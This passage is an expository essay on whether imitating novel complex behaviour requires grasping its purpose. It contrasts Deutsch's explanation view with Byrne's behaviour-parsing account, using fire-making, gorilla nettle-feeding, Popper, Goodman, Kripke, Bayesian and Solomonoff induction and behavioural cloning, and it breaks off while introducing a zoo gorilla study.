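# Whether imitation requires understanding the aims behind observed behaviour

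## What imitation is and what the dispute is about

Imitation is a way of learning in which one individual watches another do something and then does it the same way. Psychologists, biologists and the engineers who train AI systems disagree about what it requires. Some think nobody can learn a new and complicated skill by watching unless they work out what the other person is trying to do. Others think the visible pattern of the behaviour is enough.

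In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch uses the example of early humans and their campfires. The version here adds the later steps of the method. A novice watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. The elder rubs a stick hard along the groove until the wood dust smoulders, tips the ember into the kindling and blows on it until it flames. What does the novice need to know to do the same alone tomorrow, with other wood?

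A list of the elder's movements is not enough, because the new piece may be thicker or shorter and the strokes will have to change with it. Some of what the elder did matters a great deal and some hardly at all, and watching the performance doesn't show which is which. Advice on the bow drill, a fire-making tool that spins a stick against a notched board, illustrates the difference. Outdoor Life's *Survival Skills* (2011) puts the choice of materials first, and says the wood must be dead and dry but not rotten, and fairly soft. The shape of the notch seems to matter much less, and Wilderness Awareness School's *Notch Construction* reports fires made with very crude ones. A novice who copied the notch carefully but used green wood would have copied the wrong thing. The novice therefore needs to know what to keep and what to vary, and the dispute is about where that knowledge comes from.

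### Movements, organisation and results

In this dispute, imitation means acquiring a behaviour by observing another agent perform it and reproducing how it is done. Emulation means reproducing the result of an observed action by whatever means the learner chooses. A novice who sees an elder light a fire one way and then lights one by striking sparks from a flint instead is emulating. Mimicry usually means reproducing behaviour without understanding what the demonstrator intends, though some psychologists use the word for copying actions that the learner can already perform.

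The comparative psychologists Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, sort these cases by what the learner copies. Copying the action alone is mimicry, copying the result alone is emulation, and copying the goal alone is "goal emulation". They call copying all three imitative learning. The result and the goal differ when the demonstration fails. If the elder's wood is damp and gives only smoke, a learner who copies the result makes smoke, while one who copies the goal makes fire. Carpenter and Call later added context to the list, partly because an observer with a stick of a different stiffness must adjust even when trying to copy a movement exactly. The novice with new wood must also adjust.

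A learner might also copy an elaborate skill at different levels of detail. *Learning by imitation* (Byrne and Russon, 1998) gives five descriptions, from most to least detailed, of how mountain gorillas prepare bedstraw (Latin name *Galium*), a plant covered in tiny hooks. The most detailed specifies which hand picks each strand and which fingers then hold it, and the least detailed is just "eat galium". In an intermediate description, the animal picks green strands with one hand, folds in the loose ones with the other, removes the debris and eats. Byrne and Russon call the copying of fine detail action-level imitation. In program-level imitation, the learner copies the organisation, meaning the order of the stages, the parts that repeat and the way the two hands work together, and finds the exact movements by practice. The dispute is mostly about program-level copying, since the novice's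 movements have to change with the wood.

### Why the definition is contested

Around 1900 the sociologist Gabriel Tarde and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin used "imitation" for any influence of one mind on another, according to Cecilia Heyes's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This usage drew immediate complaints, and researchers introduced narrower terms over the next century. In *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025) sort current definitions into two families. Behaviour-based definitions count the copying of any observed behaviour as imitation, but intention-based definitions count only the copying of means towards a particular goal. The choice of definition affects what researchers study. The behaviour-based family points to attention as the first step in imitating, while the intention-based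 family suggests testing whether infants can tell where an action is heading.

The choice of definition also affects what counts as an answer. If imitation is defined as including a goal, then it requires a grasp of aims by definition. A learner who reproduced the whole of fire-making without grasping its aims would not be called an imitator, but the definition would not settle whether such a learner could exist.

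Heyes's own definition raises a different problem, because it hardly covers techniques such as fire-making. *Imitation*, Heyes's 2021 primer, reserves the word for copying the form of body movements, that is, how parts of the body move relative to one another. Heyes points out that making a stone hand axe depends on where, how hard and in what direction the hammer meets the stone, and that the arm movements matter only as a means to that. The same holds for making a groove in a piece of wood. A definition that suits the question has to leave open whether the learner grasps the aims, and still allow that a technique can be copied.

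Even then, the border with emulation is unclear. In experiments by Michael Tomasello and colleagues, chimpanzees watched a demonstrator rake in food that lay out of reach, then used the rake themselves without copying important details of the technique. Tomasello called this emulation. Byrne and Russon agree on what the chimpanzees did but count it as program-level imitation, arguing that the apes had copied a way of using the tool and not just the result of getting food.

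### The correspondence problem

To copy a movement, a learner has to turn what they see into something they do, whatever they know about its aim. When the elder leans over the wood and bears down on the stick, the novice sees the elder's back and arms from outside. When the novice tries it, they see their own hands from above and feel a weight and strain that they couldn't see in the elder. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore described the task as getting from movements that are "seen but unfelt" to movements that are "felt but unseen". Psychologists call this the correspondence problem.

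This problem is worse for some actions than for others. A person can learn a finger gesture by trying out positions and comparing how they look with the remembered original. That does not work for a facial expression, which the person making it cannot see, or for a bow, which looks quite different to the person bowing than to someone watching. Copying a sound is easier, because people hear their own voices much as they hear other people's. Heyes notes that emulation does not raise the problem, because the learner can adjust the objects until they look right.

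Much of fire-making therefore avoids this problem, because the novice can compare the new groove with the remembered one. The problem remains mainly for the rubbing, where pressure is hard to see. *Fire by Friction Firebuilding* (Rannie, 2003) explains that rubbing takes enough pressure and speed to grind off fine wood powder and heat it until it ignites.

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists had names for whatever solves the correspondence problem, such as "symbolic thought", but could not explain how it worked. Many inferred that imitation must be cognitively demanding. Heyes replies that something difficult to explain can still be easy to do, and proposes that ordinary association is enough. People who often see and perform the same movement at the same moment come to link the sight of it with performing it. Whether or not this proposal is right, it doesn't settle whether imitation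 requires understanding aims, because a learner could match every movement of the elder's arms without knowing that the wood must be dry.

### What counts as novel and complex

Deutsch grants that animals can copy simple acts without understanding them. His claim is about behaviour that is both novel and complex, so it needs criteria for novelty and complexity.

A behaviour is novel if it is absent from the untaught baseline, which is what comparable learners do without a demonstration. Without a baseline, researchers can easily mistake rediscovery for copying. Byrne and Russon imagine a monkey that sees another monkey eating under a coconut tree, goes over to the nuts and works out for itself how to crack them. It may end up using the same technique, but it gained only an interest in coconuts from the other monkey.

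The simplest check is to give learners the materials before any demonstration. Sieber and colleagues gave 12-month-olds 30 seconds with a toy pig wearing a hat to see whether they would take the hat off anyway. Other experimenters keep a separate group that never sees a demonstration. Carpenter and Call report that in a 1987 tool-use experiment, chimpanzees in such a group did not learn to use the tool, while those that had watched a demonstrator did. They also point out that early experiments on problem-solving in apes had no such group, which makes the successes hard to interpret. A two-action test goes further by having some learners see one method and others a different one, so that the experimenter can check whether each group favours the method it saw.

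Byrne and Russon don't accept even that as sufficient, at least where the animal can already use both methods. Seeing an action may simply make a familiar response more likely, much as hearing a word can bring it to mind. They therefore make novelty part of the definition of imitation. This novelty lies mostly in how actions are arranged. Our novice could already cut, gather, rub and blow, but had never combined these actions in a way that makes fire.

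The more steps a behaviour has, and the more they depend on one another, the more complex it is. A learner is unlikely to rediscover a complex behaviour by luck. The gorillas' plant-processing techniques have between six and ten component processes. Six steps, each used once, can go in 720 different orders, and ten can go in more than 3.6 million. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because many of the orders would fail at once and a few might work just as well, but an untaught learner still has a lot to search through. An odd hand signal, by contrast, may be novel but simple enough to copy in seconds.

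### "Requires" and "understanding"

Deutsch writes that it is "impossible" to imitate such behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. If he means logically impossible, an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute him. A machine that stored a recording of every fire anyone has ever lit, and replayed the one that best fit the wood in front of it, would copy fire-making without understanding fire, although nobody could build it. The claim is more interesting if it means that, in practice, a learner with limited time and a limited number of demonstrations has no other way to tell which steps matter. Refuting that would take a real learner that can tell which steps matter without understanding what they are for. A weaker claim is that humans do in fact copy skills by grasping aims. Experiments on children could establish this but would tell us little about gorillas or machines.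 Deutsch means more than this, since he also applies his claim to apes and artificial intelligence.

Understanding others' aims could also depend on imitation. Meltzoff holds that imitation and the understanding of other minds are causally related, and asks which underlies the other. In *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003), Richard Byrne raises the possibility that a learner must find the structure in behaviour before it can attribute intentions.

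"Understanding" is no clearer. It may mean only that the novice knows the procedure leads to fire. It may mean knowing what each step contributes, for instance that the kindling is there to catch the ember. Or it may mean knowing why the procedure works, which here involves friction, heat and the temperature at which wood powder ignites. Deutsch requires the learner to understand the end and what each step contributes, but allows that the learner may never put either into words.

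People can have one kind of understanding without another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how many communities in Africa and South America cut, soak and dry cassava, which contains cyanide, to make it safe to eat, with little insight into how the treatment works. Byrne and Russon describe a case closer to the novice's, in which Supinah, an orangutan in a rehabilitation camp in Indonesian Borneo, spent about 20 minutes trying to make a fire. She blew on a smouldering stick, poured kerosene on embers and fanned with the same lid that the camp cooks used, but she never combined heat, air, wood and kerosene at the same time and never got a proper fire going. Byrne and Russon infer that she wanted a fire. If so, she had the aim and several of the steps, with a poor grasp of how they fit together. But the aim is their interpretation of her behaviour, and someone who doubts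 it could describe the same 20 minutes as a string of copied routines.

Knowing how an action produces its result is different from knowing what the person doing it wants. Attributing goals, beliefs or intentions to another agent is called mentalizing, and a learner might understand that rubbing wood leads to fire without mentalizing about the elder who wants one. Byrne (1999) argues in *Imitation without intentionality* that copying the organisation of behaviour depends on neither kind of knowledge, and that researchers should therefore test for each separately, even in animals that do learn by imitation.

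### Imitation in machines

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write the demonstrator's policy as π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of possible situations, A the set of actions and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over those actions. A demonstration is a series of recorded pairs (s, a), each giving a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it.

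Behavioural cloning trains a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. A common way is to adjust the policy until the sum

−Σ log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs is as small as possible, which happens when the policy gives high probability to the actions that the demonstrator really took. No term in the sum stands for a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of record and infers the reward or goal that the demonstrator appears to pursue. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert acts that way. Learning theorists have worked out bounds on how far a cloned policy can drift from its demonstrator.

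The large language models behind chatbots begin as cloned policies of a sort. In next-word prediction, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. The correspondence problem does not arise, because the model both learns from text and produces text. Whether such a model comes to represent the writers' aims is a separate question, since the training objective neither requires this nor rules it out.

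### Three views

According to Deutsch's explanation view, a learner can copy new complex behaviour only by guessing what its parts are for and correcting wrong guesses. Unless the novice forms some idea of what the groove does, the next groove will be right only by luck.

On Byrne's copying view, regularities in the behaviour, together with association and practice, are enough for imitation. A novice who has watched an elder make a dozen fires has seen which steps always occur and which vary from day to day, and can reproduce the skill without knowing why the elder does it.

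On the prediction view, a learner trained to predict behaviour well across many situations comes to represent aims, because a single aim accounts for many different actions. An elder who passes over wet wood, shields the ember from the wind and starts again when it dies is trying to make a fire each time. The learner therefore acquires knowledge of aims while copying and need not have it at the start.

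## The argument that copying a new skill means guessing its purpose

Deutsch's explanation view asks more of the learner than either of its rivals. He argues for it briefly in the 2019 essay and at more length in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book about how knowledge grows. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone can describe a piece of behaviour in unlimited ways, and nothing in the behaviour shows which of its features to reproduce.
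2. To pick out the right features, a learner needs an idea of what the behaviour is for and what each part contributes.
3. The learner cannot copy this idea, because it is in the demonstrator's mind and only the behaviour is visible.
4. The learner therefore has to guess it. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner must also be able to find mistakes and correct them.
5. Making and criticising new guesses takes creativity, so a learner without creativity cannot copy behaviour that is both new and complex.

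The claim that ideas cannot be copied goes back to Deutsch's 1994 essay *The Evolution of Culture*, which takes up Richard Dawkins's notion of a meme, an idea that affects its holders' behaviour and can pass from one person to another. Memes can't be physically copied as genes are, because a learner has no access to how someone else's brain stores an idea, and two brains probably store the same idea differently. People have to work ideas out for themselves, using other people's behaviour as a clue. The novice at the campfire, for example, sees the elder pass over a damp handful of kindling but has to guess why.

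In the book, Deutsch concludes that there is no such thing as "just imitating the behaviour". A person must know the ideas behind a behaviour before they can imitate it, so they cannot have got the ideas by imitating. If two people end up behaving alike, the second has rediscovered what the first knew. In the 2019 essay he keeps this account of learners guessing and correcting, but now calls the process "knowledgeable imitation".

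Deutsch uses the way students learn physics to explain why skills don't drift apart within a few generations, even if every learner guesses afresh. A good theory is hard to alter without spoiling it, so students who criticise their own guesses, with help from books and teachers, end up with the theory its author had, whether or not they care about being faithful to the author. Fire-making might stay stable in the same way. A novice who takes the groove for decoration may cut it in the wrong place, get no ember and have a reason to reconsider.

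But a novice with no theory about the groove could also correct mistakes by cutting it somewhere else and seeing how the wood responds. Deutsch's argument therefore also requires that blind trial be too slow. If each of ten steps could go three ways, there would be 59,049 versions to try, and a good guess about what the groove does would rule out most of them. Watching the elder also rules out many versions, but how many depends on how much ambiguity a learner can remove without thinking about purposes.

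Deutsch points out that native English speakers can be mistaken about why they said "the" in a given sentence, and that people who follow customs often give false explanations for them, even to themselves. This makes his view harder to test, because any test has to rely on what learners do rather than what they say. A novice who lights fires reliably but gives a nonsensical explanation of the groove is not a counterexample, since the novice may understand the groove without being able to describe it.

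### Popper on observation and similarity

The idea that behaviour does not show which of its features matter comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Murphy (2025) recounts that Popper told a group of physicists he was teaching in Vienna in the 1920s to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In *Science*, the opening chapter of Conjectures and Refutations, Popper (1962) concludes that simply telling people to observe is absurd. An observer needs a task, an interest or a problem, because there is no end of things to notice in a lecture room.

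Deutsch's chapter *The Evolution of Creativity* changes the instruction in Popper's lecture from "observe" to "imitate". A student who wants to imitate Popper giving the lecture might walk to the podium, push him aside and stand where he stood. The student might instead put on an Austrian accent, or speak normally because Popper was speaking normally. The student might even do nothing that day and use the same trick on their own students years later. Each of these responses fits some description of what Popper did.

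Popper also used an argument about similarity against David Hume. Hume had said that people come to believe in regularities by habit, after seeing one kind of event follow another many times. Popper replied that no two events are exactly alike. They count as a repetition only for someone who treats them as similar, so a point of view has to come before the repetition. He mentions an experiment in which someone held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some puppies. The puppies sniffed it once and ran away. A few days later they bounded off, sneezing, at the mere sight of a cigarette or even a rolled piece of white paper. They had needed only one experience, and they themselves treated the paper and the cigarette as the same kind of thing.

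Anyone who thinks a novice can learn fire-making from regularities alone faces a real difficulty. By watching a dozen fires being made, the novice can learn which steps always occur, but only if they already sort different movements into steps. Two strokes of the stick differ in length, speed and angle, so the novice needs some way to group them as rubbing.

### Goodman's "grue" and Kripke's rule

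The problem also arises outside the copying of behaviour. A review of Popper's book, *Conjectures and Refutations* (2011), compares the view he opposed to an intelligence test that gives a row of numbers and asks for the next one. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the obvious rule of doubling, which gives 16, but they also fit the rule n² − n + 2, which gives 14.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem using colours in Fact, Fiction, and Forecast (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. A novice could form a similar rule about fires, such as rubbing along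 the groove until the end of the year and along the bark after that, and every fire the novice has seen would fit it.

Nobody is tempted by such a rule, but it is hard to say why. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue". Deutsch's standard that a good explanation should be hard to vary suggests a different objection, that the date in "grue" is arbitrary and could be changed at will. Both answers exclude the rule, but Goodman's relies only on past usage and needs no explanation of why emeralds are green.

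Saul Kripke's puzzle, from Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language (1982), is more awkward for Deutsch. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation he calls "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that this person meant "plus" all along. He finds no fact about their behaviour or their mind that settles this, because any instruction they gave themselves could also be read in a deviant way.

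A guess about purpose is ambiguous too. A novice who guesses that the groove is there to collect hot dust still has to apply that idea to new cases, and the idea doesn't itself determine how much dust is enough on a kind of wood that nobody has tried. If ambiguity in the behaviour calls for an explanation, then ambiguity in the explanation would seem to call for another, and so on without end. At some point the learner must carry on in whatever way comes naturally. Someone who doubts Deutsch can then ask why doing so could not have dealt with the ambiguity in the first place.

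### Parrots, apes and built-in meanings

Deutsch explains how animals copy one another despite the ambiguity by arguing that parrots and apes already know the meaning of every action they can copy, although they could not state it. Each action has exactly one meaning for them, a fixed definition of how to do the same thing in different circumstances. An ape recognises each element of a behaviour immediately. It then relates the elements to one another statistically, as in Byrne's model of gorilla learning, and never discovers how one element helps another to work.

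This would make apes inflexible. Suppose the elder blows softly to feed the ember but sharply to clear loose dirt from the groove. A person can see two different actions. An ape with a single meaning for blowing could copy the blowing, but it could not learn that the softness matters for the ember and the sharpness for the dirt. The 2019 essay calls this kind of copying "aping". Deutsch attributes it to "inborn hacks" such as the mirror-neuron system, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. He says that behaviours copied in this way are "drastically limited in complexity".

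The account of apes weakens the argument about people. If an ape can resolve unlimited ambiguity with built-in meanings, then a learner can do so without an explanation. Ambiguity alone shows only that the learner needs some bias, meaning a tendency to treat certain features as important and ignore others.

Popper's argument supports no more than this either. He agreed that every observation rests on an earlier expectation, and he traced the series back to inborn expectations, such as a newborn's expectation of being fed. He also borrowed the remark that a hungry animal divides its surroundings into edible and inedible things. Hunger is a point of view in the sense his argument requires, but it is not an explanation. *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework 2* (Hackethal, 2024) reproduces a passage from Popper's later book *The Myth of the Framework* in which Popper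 says that no observation is free of theory and invites readers to compare human observation with that of an ant or a spider, though spiders presumably do not guess at explanations.

Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from much the same premise. *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of a book by Heyes, describes the "poverty of the stimulus" argument that a learner's surroundings contain too little evidence to account for what the learner comes to know. Evolutionary psychologists use it to argue that natural selection must have supplied the rest, whereas Deutsch says that the learner's own guesses supply it. The shortage of evidence is compatible with both explanations.

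A bias can also come from experience. The novice has probably spent years around people who split, carried and burned wood, and has had many chances to notice that dampness matters and that which hand someone uses rarely does. Heyes reports that chimpanzees raised by humans are better at imitating actions on objects than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, and about as good as children aged 18 to 30 months. The difference between the two groups of chimpanzees presumably comes from upbringing. Being raised by humans may have taught them which features of human actions matter, or something about what humans are trying to do. Either way, the result counts against the idea that an ape's ways of copying are entirely fixed at birth.

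Deutsch could answer that a stock of ready-made meanings covers only familiar elements, so a learner relying on it could never copy anything truly new. This is a good point about new elements, but much of the novelty in a skill lies in how its elements are arranged. If an ape can use statistics to put familiar elements in the right order, it might produce behaviour that is both new and complex. Deutsch then has to rely on his factual claim that such copying is drastically limited. He does not say in the essay where the limit falls, and the gorillas' skill, with six to ten component processes, is already beyond what most people would call simple.

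### Can Bayesian learning produce new guesses?

A learner might instead begin with several possible purposes for an action, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as evidence comes in. This is Bayesian updating, and it follows the formula

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

where h is a hypothesis, d is what the learner observes, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner is considering. Suppose the novice has two ideas about the groove. It may mark the wood as the elder's property, which the novice thinks 80 per cent likely, or it may keep the stick from slipping, which gets the other 20 per cent. The stick then slips and the elder cuts the groove deeper. The novice reckons that this had a 10 per cent chance of happening if the groove is a mark and a 90 per cent chance if it is a guide. By the formula, the probability that the groove is a guide rises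 from 20 to about 69 per cent.

The groove also collects the hot dust that becomes the ember. If the novice has never thought of that, it does not appear in the sum, so its probability is zero. The formula multiplies this zero by the likelihood of what the novice sees, so it stays at zero however many fires the novice watches. Deutsch's objection to the Bayesian account is that updating can fine-tune the guesses a learner already has, or at best choose among them, but can't produce a new one.

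In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a scheme in which no new guesses are necessary. Instead of listing a few hypotheses, the learner includes every one that a computer program could express. The observations become a string x of zeros and ones, and each program counts as a hypothesis about how the string continues. Before seeing anything, the learner gives the string the weight

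M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about one millionth. Short programs count for more, but every program counts for something. If any program can express the truth about the groove, that truth has some probability from the start. Solomonoff also proved that such a learner makes only a limited amount of error in total. When the data come from a source with computable probabilities, the expected squared errors in predicting each bit add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, however long the data go on, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities.

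Nobody can compute M. The learner would have to know which programs will eventually print x and which will run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can determine this. A computer can approach M from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how much is still missing. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor rates more likely, so the predictor gets every bit wrong.

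Even a search that is bound to succeed may take too long. One standard method, devised by Leonid Levin, runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. To find a program 100 bits long, it may need about 2^100 (more than 10^30) times as long as that program takes to run. Solomonoff's scheme shows that a Bayesian learner could have the right hypothesis in advance, but it does not explain how a novice with a human brain comes to think of hot dust within a few afternoons.

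A more practical learner could build hypotheses from parts. Suppose the novice knows 30 effects that an action can have, such as drying, holding or heating, and is watching a skill with ten steps. There are 30^10 ways to assign one effect to each step, or about 590 trillion. The novice can construct any of them on demand without having listed them, and can use the evidence to decide which ones to construct next. Whether such a guess is new or "already existed" in the novice's stock of parts depends largely on how one uses those words. Deutsch's objection is much weaker against a learner that can combine ideas than against one with a short fixed list.

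Deutsch also accepts part of the reply. In an online discussion of another of his essays, *Creative blocks*, one commenter argues that creativity must be some form of search, since there is no other way to find an unprecedented solution. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search "in the broadest sense", through a space of ideas too large to cover exhaustively, but says it has no predetermined objective, because people invent and revise their objectives as they go along. That may well be true of science, but it is less obviously true of the novice, who has one fixed objective, to get the wood to light, and finds out within minutes whether an attempt has worked.

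### Why creativity evolved

Deutsch also argues from evolution. He writes that human technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress, so natural selection can't have favoured people for their ability to innovate. Yet humans evolved creative minds, which raises the question of what those minds were for.

The book pairs this puzzle with the question of how people pass on ideas that nobody can copy. Deutsch's answer to both is that creativity evolved because it let people acquire knowledge that others already had. He argues that rediscovering an old idea takes the same mechanism as discovering a new one, so people who had become able to rediscover ideas could automatically discover new ones. He adds that blind, deaf and paralysed people acquire human ideas more or less in full, and infers that creativity is enough without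 fine motor control or any other special adaptation. This is good evidence that people can take in a culture without copying movements, but it has less bearing on someone who learns a manual skill by watching.

Deutsch thinks early humans were creative but invented little because of their cultures. Ideas that spread unchanged tend to win out over ideas that people keep altering, and he thinks prehistoric societies used reward and punishment to train children out of wanting novelty. His examples of cruelty, such as slavery and the burning of infidels, come from recorded history. His evidence for prehistory is the lack of progress itself, which could have other explanations.

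One of them is that innovation may not lead to more innovation by itself. Deutsch assumes that if people had used their creativity for anything except imitation, each innovation would have led to more, and progress would have been exponential. Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *On innovation*, argue that this happens only if culture makes people more creative. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, whose work is the subject of LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), hold that human brains are not very clever in isolation and that a society's rate of innovation depends heavily on social conditions. On their account, inventive people in small, scattered groups could have had useful ideas that never added up to visible progress. Deutsch says in a footnote that population size has never been the biggest factor, and gives ancient Athens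 as his example. But Athens was a large city with writing, so its success is weak evidence about what held back small bands of hunters.

Even if he is right that selection favoured the preservation of culture, it does not follow that preserving culture takes creativity. The psychologist Susan Blackmore also believes that brains evolved to spread memes. In *Evolution and Memes*, she argues that successful memes favoured genes for copying them, which led to a brain that works as "a selective imitation device". In *Infinite Stupidity*, the biologist Mark Pagel argues that copiers probably do better than innovators today because innovation is so hard. Neither account requires the copier to rediscover anything.

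Deutsch accepts Blackmore's idea that brains evolved to replicate memes, but says that the "laws of epistemology" make human memes impossible without creativity. Those laws restate the argument about ambiguity and guessing, so the evolutionary story can't serve as separate evidence for the explanation view. If people can copy skills without creativity, the story no longer explains why creativity evolved.

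### The claim about AI

In 2019 Deutsch wrote that neither the artificial intelligence of the time nor any living ape other than humans could imitate novel complex behaviour. He said that no computer program to date had any idea what it was doing or why. His main example is the chess engine. He says that since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved these engines by increasingly restricting the search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A program built this way can't decide to play for an interesting position instead of a win.

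Chess engines of this kind are a poor test of the claim because they do not learn by watching anyone. Behavioural cloning does start from demonstrations, but the essay does not discuss it. Deutsch's claim about the AI of 2019 could also be false even if his general argument is right. If someone showed that a program copies new and complex behaviour, Deutsch could reply that the program must contain guesses about purposes. He could then keep the explanation view, but he would have to give up his claim that programs have no idea what they are doing.

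Deciding between these would require finding out how the program works, and Deutsch agrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says that a computer's joke may be evidence for or against thinking, because the program is thinking if it created the knowledge in the joke but not if its designer did. With a policy trained on human demonstrations, the knowledge may instead have come from the demonstrators, a possibility he leaves out.

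## The argument that copying needs no grasp of purpose

Byrne developed the copying view to explain how young gorillas learn to prepare difficult food. He wanted an explanation that used only what an observer can see and was precise enough for a machine to carry out. He called the 1999 version string parsing and the 2003 version behaviour parsing, and both work in much the same way.

### Finding structure in repeated performances

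A skilled performance is a smooth stream of movement, so the learner first has to divide it into pieces. Byrne proposes that watchers pick out whatever they can already do. *From parsing actions to understanding intentions* (Byrne, 2012) adds that the pieces can be any size. Someone watching an unfamiliar craft may notice single finger movements, while an expert sees whole stages as units. A change in an object, such as a leafy stem becoming bare, can also serve as a piece, but the learner must then find out how to produce it.

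Suppose the novice at the campfire can already perform each of the elder's actions and watches the elder make five fires. The elder sometimes turns the wood over (T) and peels off bark (P). The other actions are cutting the groove (C), gathering kindling (G), rubbing (R), pushing the dust together (D), tipping the ember into the kindling (E) and blowing (B), after which flames appear (F). H stands for the elder scratching an ear, and a vertical bar marks a pause.

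1. C G R D R D E B F
2. T P C G R D R D R D | E B F
3. C H G R D E B F
4. T P C | G R D R D E B F
5. C G R D R D R D R D H E B F

No single line shows how the skill is organised, but comparing them helps. Flames mark the end of each performance, so the novice can line the strings up. C, G, R, D, E and B occur every time and in the same order, so the novice keeps them. H occurs twice, in different places, so the novice drops it. T and P also occur in only two performances, but always together and always at the start, which suggests an optional stage. R and D repeat as a pair, between one and four times, so they look like a unit that the elder goes through again and again. The pauses fit this grouping, since none of them separates R from the D that follows or T from P. The novice ends up with what Byrne calls a statistical sketch:

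[T P] → C → G → (R D), repeated → E → B → F

The last step is to link actions to their circumstances and effects. If the elder peeled the bark only on the two wet mornings, and always stopped rubbing when the dust smoked, the novice can do the same. The novice doesn't need to know that damp wood is hard to heat, or that the elder wants a fire. Byrne mentions an unpublished program called LAWE that used some of these principles and apparently simulated how children learn long division from worked examples.

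The method needs many performances. If the elder scratches an ear at four fires out of five, the novice has about a 33 per cent chance of seeing the scratch at all of the first five fires, and would then copy it. After 20 fires the chance is about 1 per cent. Watching a film of one fire 20 times would not help, because any scratch in it would appear every time. Byrne accepts that parsing can't explain how infants over 16 months pick out the key parts of an action they have seen only once.

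Watching more performances doesn't help the novice recognise an unnecessary habit if the elder never breaks it. In all five strings the elder gathers kindling after cutting the groove, so the novice will too, although the order makes no difference. Someone who knew what the kindling was for could gather it the day before.

Whether the sketch leaves out purpose altogether depends on how much "purpose" covers. The sketch includes the flames. Byrne says in the 2012 chapter that an animal can treat the usual result of a sequence as its intention, and he calls a reliable correlation a "Pretty Good Cause". He also raises the "heretical" possibility that people run most of their everyday social lives this way, and think about mental states mainly when explaining or excusing what someone did.

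The overlap with purpose may go further. Planer (2023), in *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, reports that neuroscientists commonly count part of an action as a unit when the agent has a goal for that part. If so, R and D belong together because the elder has the goal of collecting hot dust, and a novice who recovers the grouping has recovered an outline of the elder's goals without knowing that they are goals. Deutsch thinks the learner must also know what each part contributes. The novice learns from the sketch that rubbing comes before tipping out the ember, but not that rubbing makes the ember.

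### Gorillas and stinging nettles

The main evidence that any animal learns this way comes from mountain gorillas at Karisoke in Rwanda, which eat a stinging nettle called *Laportea*. A gorilla pulls a stem within reach and slides a half-closed hand up it to strip off the leaves. It twists or levers off the leaf stalks, which carry many of the stings, and drops them. It then folds the leaves over its thumb, grips the folded bundle and puts it in its mouth, mostly without touching its lips. It may repeat the early steps to gather a bigger handful. Young gorillas start handling nettles only at about two, because the stings put them off. By then they have watched their mothers prepare many hundreds of nettles.

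Byrne's case for copying starts from the observation that gorillas in a local population organise the technique in nearly the same way, although their grips, the fingers they use and their preferred hands differ, even between mother and offspring. Parsing would produce this pattern, since it keeps the order of the stages and leaves the details to practice. The same pattern would also appear if the shape of the plant and of the gorilla's hand allowed only one sensible method. Injured animals provide a partial test of that explanation. If hand and plant alone determined the technique, gorillas and chimpanzees with hands maimed by snares should end up with different techniques, but they acquire the same organisation as the others and adjust the details to their injuries.

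A female called Picasso was the only adult that did not fold her nettles. She had grown up lower on the mountain, where the nettle does not grow, so she had probably never watched an adult prepare it. Her youngster was the only other gorilla in the study population that did not fold them. This fits the theory well, but the evidence comes from only one family.

A complicated skill can also spread without copying. Black rats in pine forests near Jerusalem strip the scales off pine cones in a spiral, starting at the base. Rats new to the technique don't discover it when they have only whole cones, even if they are hungry, but they do learn it if people give them nearly stripped cones first and then progressively less stripped ones. Byrne thinks young rats probably learn by stealing half-stripped cones from their mothers. He rules this out for the gorillas because in 510 hours of observation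 he never saw an infant take a partly prepared plant from its mother. He also saw no teaching.

### Do untaught gorillas do the same?

Byrne's argument lacks a baseline, because nobody had seen how a mountain gorilla handles nettles if it has never watched another gorilla eat them. Tennie, Hedwig and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Study of Nettle Feeding in Captive Gorillas*, tried to approximate one by giving European nettles to 12 western lowland gorillas in three zoos. Wild western gorillas aren't known to eat nettles, so the zoo gorillas are unlikely to have brought a technique from Africa.

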